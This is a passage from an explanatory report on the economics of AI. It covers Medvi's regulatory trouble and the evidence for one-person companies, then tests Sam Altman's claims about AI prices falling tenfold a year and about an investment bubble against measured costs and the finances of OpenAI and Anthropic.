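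The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes itself and the FDA does not approve. The letter said that the website medvi.io falsely suggested that Medvi made the drugs and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency sent 30 such letters that day, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

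Gallagher replied that an affiliate ran medvi.io and that Medvi itself had "never received a letter from the FDA". The denial is hard to believe, because the letter is addressed to MEDVi, LLC. Harrison Dupré found from archived copies that Medvi's main site had also shown the same kind of Medvi-branded bottles that the FDA objected to, and appeared to remove them only after the warning (*AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*). The Times later amended its profile to mention the legal and regulatory actions (Harrison Dupré, *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*).

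Some critics doubt the sales figures too. Marcus, in *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company*, quotes a friend who asks why revenue would be "the only thing they're telling the truth about". Others thought the website had too little traffic for so many customers. The Times said it had checked revenue and profit against Medvi's financial records, which is better evidence than a guess from web traffic, though it is not an audit. The $1.8 billion figure is less reliable because it was a projection from the first months of the year.

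The FDA's limits on copied drugs matter for the valuation because a buyer would be paying for future profit. Pharmacies may copy an approved drug during a shortage, but the FDA declared the shortages of the two main GLP-1 ingredients over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and called the result personalised. The FDA said on 1 April 2026 that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for that patient. It sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

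Medvi also faces a class action in California over spam emails. The plaintiffs want $1,000 per email and say the class has at least 100,000 members. If each member received one email, the claim would total at least $100 million, more than the company's estimated profit for 2025, although such cases often settle for far less.

A larger staff might have caught the fake doctors before the public did, but it does not guarantee good conduct. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sued Hims & Hers in July, alleging that the company had shared customers' health data with advertisers (Godoy, 2026, *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info*).

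### Smaller companies with cleaner claims

Maor Shlomo's Base44 is a more straightforward success on a much smaller scale. Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, built a tool that lets people make apps by describing them in ordinary language. In June 2025, about six months after starting the company, he sold it to the website builder Wix for around $80 million, plus later payments that depended on results. He was the sole owner, but he had eight employees by then.

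Broca has stayed closer to the rules. He founded his company, which sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, in December 2025. By July it had 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year. At ten times revenue, it would be worth $100 million. He has raised $30 million from investors, which would have bought only 3% of the company at a $1 billion valuation.

No undisputed one-person billion-dollar company seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Amodei's forecast has less than a month left to come true. Medvi could still satisfy a generous reading of it, since Amodei spoke of one employee and Gallagher has exactly one, but the company would first need a valuation. The headline of a November report, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), uses a figure a thousand times smaller.

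Competition is another reason to expect few such companies. If AI lets one person build a business quickly, it also lets others copy it, which reduces the profit that a high valuation depends on. A lawsuit against OpenLoop, for example, describes Medvi, which is not a defendant, as one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that used the same supplier. A lone founder needs something that rivals can't copy, such as a well-known brand or a large network of users, and cheap programming doesn't provide that.

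### Solo founders and "zero person" startups

The broader claim, that AI lets people run businesses without staff, has much better support. The payments company Stripe found that thousands of one-person businesses on its platform had revenue above $1 million. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number with more than $10 million tripled. These figures, which ifeng also takes from the Wall Street Journal, cover only businesses that use Stripe, so some of the increase may come from Stripe's growth.

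Government data show a similar trend. Taylor Bowley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute, found that applications to start businesses in the information sector, which includes software, rose by nearly 45% in a year, more than in any other sector. The share of those applicants who planned to hire also fell more than in any other sector. The data do not include a separate count of one-person companies, and many applications never lead to a working business. Mazzo writes in *The rise of the solo startup*, an article for Base44, that 60% of new business owners relied on AI for their launches in 2025, but Base44 sells such AI tools.

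In March 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Altman described entrepreneurs in India who were trying to go further and build "zero person" startups by prompting an AI to produce the software, legal work and customer support. He described only attempts, and even such a company has an owner who must answer for what the AI does. In August he forecast a boom in small businesses, and judging by the application figures, one may have begun.

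It may not help people who are looking for a job. Across the economy, business applications that include plans to hire have stayed roughly flat, while the rest have risen. Most of the new owners will also earn far less than Gallagher or Broca. Troy Johnston of Orlando, who used AI to write an app that helps people get the most from their credit-card benefits, makes about $3,000 a month.

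## The falling price of AI and the remark about a bubble

In February 2025, Altman predicted in *Three Observations* that AI would become far cheaper. He made two other claims about the economics of AI in the same piece.

Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means that if one improvement takes ten times the resources, a second improvement of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount. He also claimed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Finally, he claimed that as intelligence rises in equal steps, the value of each step grows at a "super-exponential" rate, meaning faster than the resources needed to reach it. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future."

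That conclusion depends on the claim about value, for which Altman gave no measurement. He gave one example of the fall in price, a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A token is the unit of text that AI companies charge for, usually a short word or part of one. The example seems to name the wrong model. In price data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, a million tokens cost $37.50 with the original GPT-4 and $7.50 with GPT-4o, a fivefold fall. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024, cost 26 cents, a nearly 150-fold fall from GPT-4. The smaller model beat early GPT-4 at mathematics but not on a broad test of knowledge.

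### Tenfold a year

At the Federal Reserve in July 2025, Altman said OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold in each of the last five years, and would probably do so for the next five, "maybe even more". He borrowed an old slogan about electricity to say the world was about to get intelligence "too cheap to meter", though he admitted that electricity had never become that cheap.

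If the price of AI falls tenfold each year, it falls 100,000-fold in five years. *Three Observations* compares the yearly fall with Moore's law, which it gives as a doubling every 18 months. That rate amounts to about a tenfold improvement in five years, so Altman was forecasting that AI would make the same gain every year.

His own example implied a slower fall, of about fourfold a year. He said that an application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost 10 cents in 2030, a millionfold drop over ten years. But the $100,000 is the price of programmers' work, while the 10 cents is the price of using AI. He did not expect physical work to get cheaper too. In the same example, the price of an emergency parcel delivery rises from $100 to $1,000.

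### What the price measurements show

Researchers measure how fast AI gets cheaper by picking a test score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this with six tests for the period from April 2023 to March 2025. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. It fell 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

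On these figures, Altman's tenfold fall is close to the bottom of the range. But a price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses, and newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used, which gives the cost of running the whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes no fall at all.

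Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost fell much faster for good models than for poor ones, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The same slowdown appears in Epoch AI's data for a single level of AI. The price of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold in the nine months to December 2023, then only about threefold in the next ten. Overall, it fell from $60 per million tokens in 2021 to 7 cents by October 2024. A 100,000-fold fall would have taken it to a sixteenth of a cent.

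So the price of a given level of AI does fall roughly "tenfold a year" while that level is fairly new, but it doesn't keep falling that fast for five years. Altman's longer claim holds only if each year's fall is measured on a newer and better model than the last. Someone who wants the abilities of last year's best model still benefits from these falls, but a business that found GPT-3 good enough will see small savings from now on.

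Per-token figures for 2025 look better for Altman. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports in *State of AI* (2025) that the price of models as capable as o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, fell 128-fold over the year. In 2026, according to an interview summary titled *Sam Altman*, he claimed that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4. Prices within a single market tier, not adjusted for quality, fall much more slowly, probably because sellers pass on much of the progress as better models at similar prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years.

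Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in the price of AI to better algorithms and training. Cheaper hardware adds a factor of about 1.4, and most of the rest may come from competition reducing sellers' margins. Competition can't keep lowering prices this way forever, because margins can only fall to zero.

### Why the bills rise

If the price of AI falls tenfold and a company uses thirty times as much, its bill triples. The best-known case from 2026 is Uber, whose technology chief said in the spring that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year after its engineers adopted AI coding tools.

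Agents are a large part of the reason. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at each step, and a single task can take 20 to 100 exchanges with the model, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk by a founder of Artificial Analysis. The company roughly estimates that smaller models cut the computation per query to a tenth, and that better software and better chips each cut the cost to a third, which together make a query about 90 times cheaper. But by the same estimates, the largest models need 5 times the computation per query, reasoning uses 10 times the tokens, and agents make 20 times as many requests. A task that needs all three takes 1,000 times the computation and costs about 11 times as much as before.

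Buyers also pay far more for small gains in quality at the top end. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has reported a cost per task, which is the total cost of running its set of tests divided by the number of tasks. On its *LLM Leaderboard* of late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the top score, 65, and cost $26.54 a task. A score of 62 cost $4.00, and a score of 57 cost $1.01. Customers also don't automatically get the lowest price for the quality they need. Of two models scoring 50 and 51, one cost $9.95 a task and the other cost 96 cents.

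Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a given test has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. This rise would matter less if most people used older models, and by one count they do. The investor Tunguz reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, go to models below the state of the art, and that the six most popular of these cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5. But if the other 16% of tokens cost forty times as much each, they make up nearly 90% of the spending.

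The heaviest users may show where AI spending is going. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at what a customer would pay, has been doubling about every month. At that rate, the increase would offset a tenfold yearly price cut in less than four months. AI may well become too cheap to meter for simple questions, but OpenAI's business customers still pay by the token, and those charges matter more to them than they did in 2025.

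Altman has also told a Morgan Stanley conference that AI will push prices down across the world economy. Futurism's *Big Spenders* contrasted this with the Federal Reserve's continuing worry about inflation. *Three Observations* had been more careful. It predicted that the prices of many goods would "eventually" fall dramatically, but that land and luxury goods would become more expensive.

### The dinner of August 2025

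On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the Federal Reserve conference, Altman had dinner with a group of reporters in San Francisco. He told them that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI, according to Heath (2025) in The Verge article *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He compared the moment to the dot-com years, when investors got carried away even though the internet was important. He called the valuations of some tiny startups "insane" and said that someone was going to lose "a phenomenal amount of money". He also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and that he expected the economy as a whole to gain.

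These statements can be reconciled. People who overpay for shares lose money to the people who sold them, but the cables, chips and software stay in use. Altman had already described such a case at the Federal Reserve, where he likened AI to the transistor. He said semiconductor companies had a short, huge boom and most then faded into the background, while the gains spread through the whole of society. He added that people would not be talking about "AI companies for very long". That outcome would be good for users of AI but could be bad for investors in AI companies, including his own.

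The remark is harder to reconcile with *Three Observations*, published six months earlier, in which Altman saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially. If investors are overexcited, that is a reason. Even if the essay was about what computing power can achieve and the remark at the dinner was about share prices, OpenAI has to raise the money for its data centres from those same investors.

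The price forecast makes the difficulty worse. A company that spends billions training a model faces rivals selling the same quality for a tenth of the price a year later, so it has perhaps a year or two to earn the money back. OpenAI replies in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, and that the added use brings in revenue. If prices fall tenfold a year, revenue will grow only if use at each level of quality grows more than tenfold a year or customers keep moving to more expensive models, and so far both have happened.

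On a less charitable reading, Altman was implying that OpenAI was not part of the bubble. His example of excess was a startup with three people and an idea. At the time, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in its previous funding round. A warning about other companies does not hurt such a sale and may steer money towards the leader. But Altman also said nobody knew who would lose money, and his phrase "investors as a whole" includes OpenAI's investors.

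### Altman on government support

Altman faced more questions about his own company as its spending commitments grew. That autumn the investor Brad Gerstner asked him how a company with $13 billion in revenue could promise to spend $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and that he could find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 17 October 2025), Altman said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. In early November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips, and soon withdrew the word. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. If OpenAI failed,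 he wrote, other companies would carry on. He explained that his insurer remark had been about catastrophes such as a large cyberattack carried out with AI. Even without a guarantee, the government may rescue a company that owes enough money to enough banks.

### Has the bubble burst?

Altman gave no date and named no companies, so no single event can prove him wrong. In a bubble, investors pay more than later profits justify, so nobody can be sure there is one until those profits are known. The evidence would support him if startups from 2025 closed or sold for less than their investors put in, or if AI companies had to raise money at lower valuations or defaulted on debts. If most of the companies funded that summer earned enough to justify their valuations, he was wrong. A fall in share prices would be weaker evidence, because markets also fall for other reasons and recover.

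Judged by OpenAI's own valuation, investors in August 2025 were too cautious. The employee share sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, and a funding round that closed in March 2026 raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Because that total includes the $122 billion of new money, existing shares had gained about 46% in under six months, not the 70% that the two valuations suggest. The planned public offering, which Altman has ruled out for 2026, could value the company at about $1 trillion. But valuations also rise during a bubble, so these increases don't rule one out.

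Revenue is better evidence. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more than that. Altman put its commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure for computing spending, about $600 billion by 2030.

Anthropic has grown faster. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) cites a securities filing that puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little to do with how the business performed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure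 in the quarter, close to 60% of revenue. It also estimates that this spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Customers on that scale are hard to explain as pure mania. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating costs, whereas many dot-com companies had almost no sales. The risk is that Anthropic has future commitments of about $895 billion, or 13 times its current yearly revenue, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, enough to keep up with the growth in computing costs. If growth slows much further while the contracts stay fixed, Anthropic will need new money from investors to honour them.

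The large cloud companies that build most of the data centres are much richer, but they too are running short of cash. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecast in June that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations by the end of the year, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Reuters (2026) reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned in late November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing includes deals in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, so trouble at one soon spreads to the other. Debt makes the AI boom more dangerous than one funded from profits, because a lender who is not repaid may have to cut off other borrowers.

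Share prices had fallen somewhat by then, but the Bank still found them "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. Going into December 2026, the market had cooled but not crashed. Altman's view that investors were "overexcited" was still reasonable, though events had neither confirmed nor refuted it.

His other claim, that the economy would gain, has modest support so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, and that the gain is about 0.6% when the stock market boom is included. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Altman was thinking of the long run, in which AI does useful work whoever owns the shares. For now, on Furman's figures, about half of the gain comes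 from high share prices, and that half would disappear if investors decided they had been overexcited.
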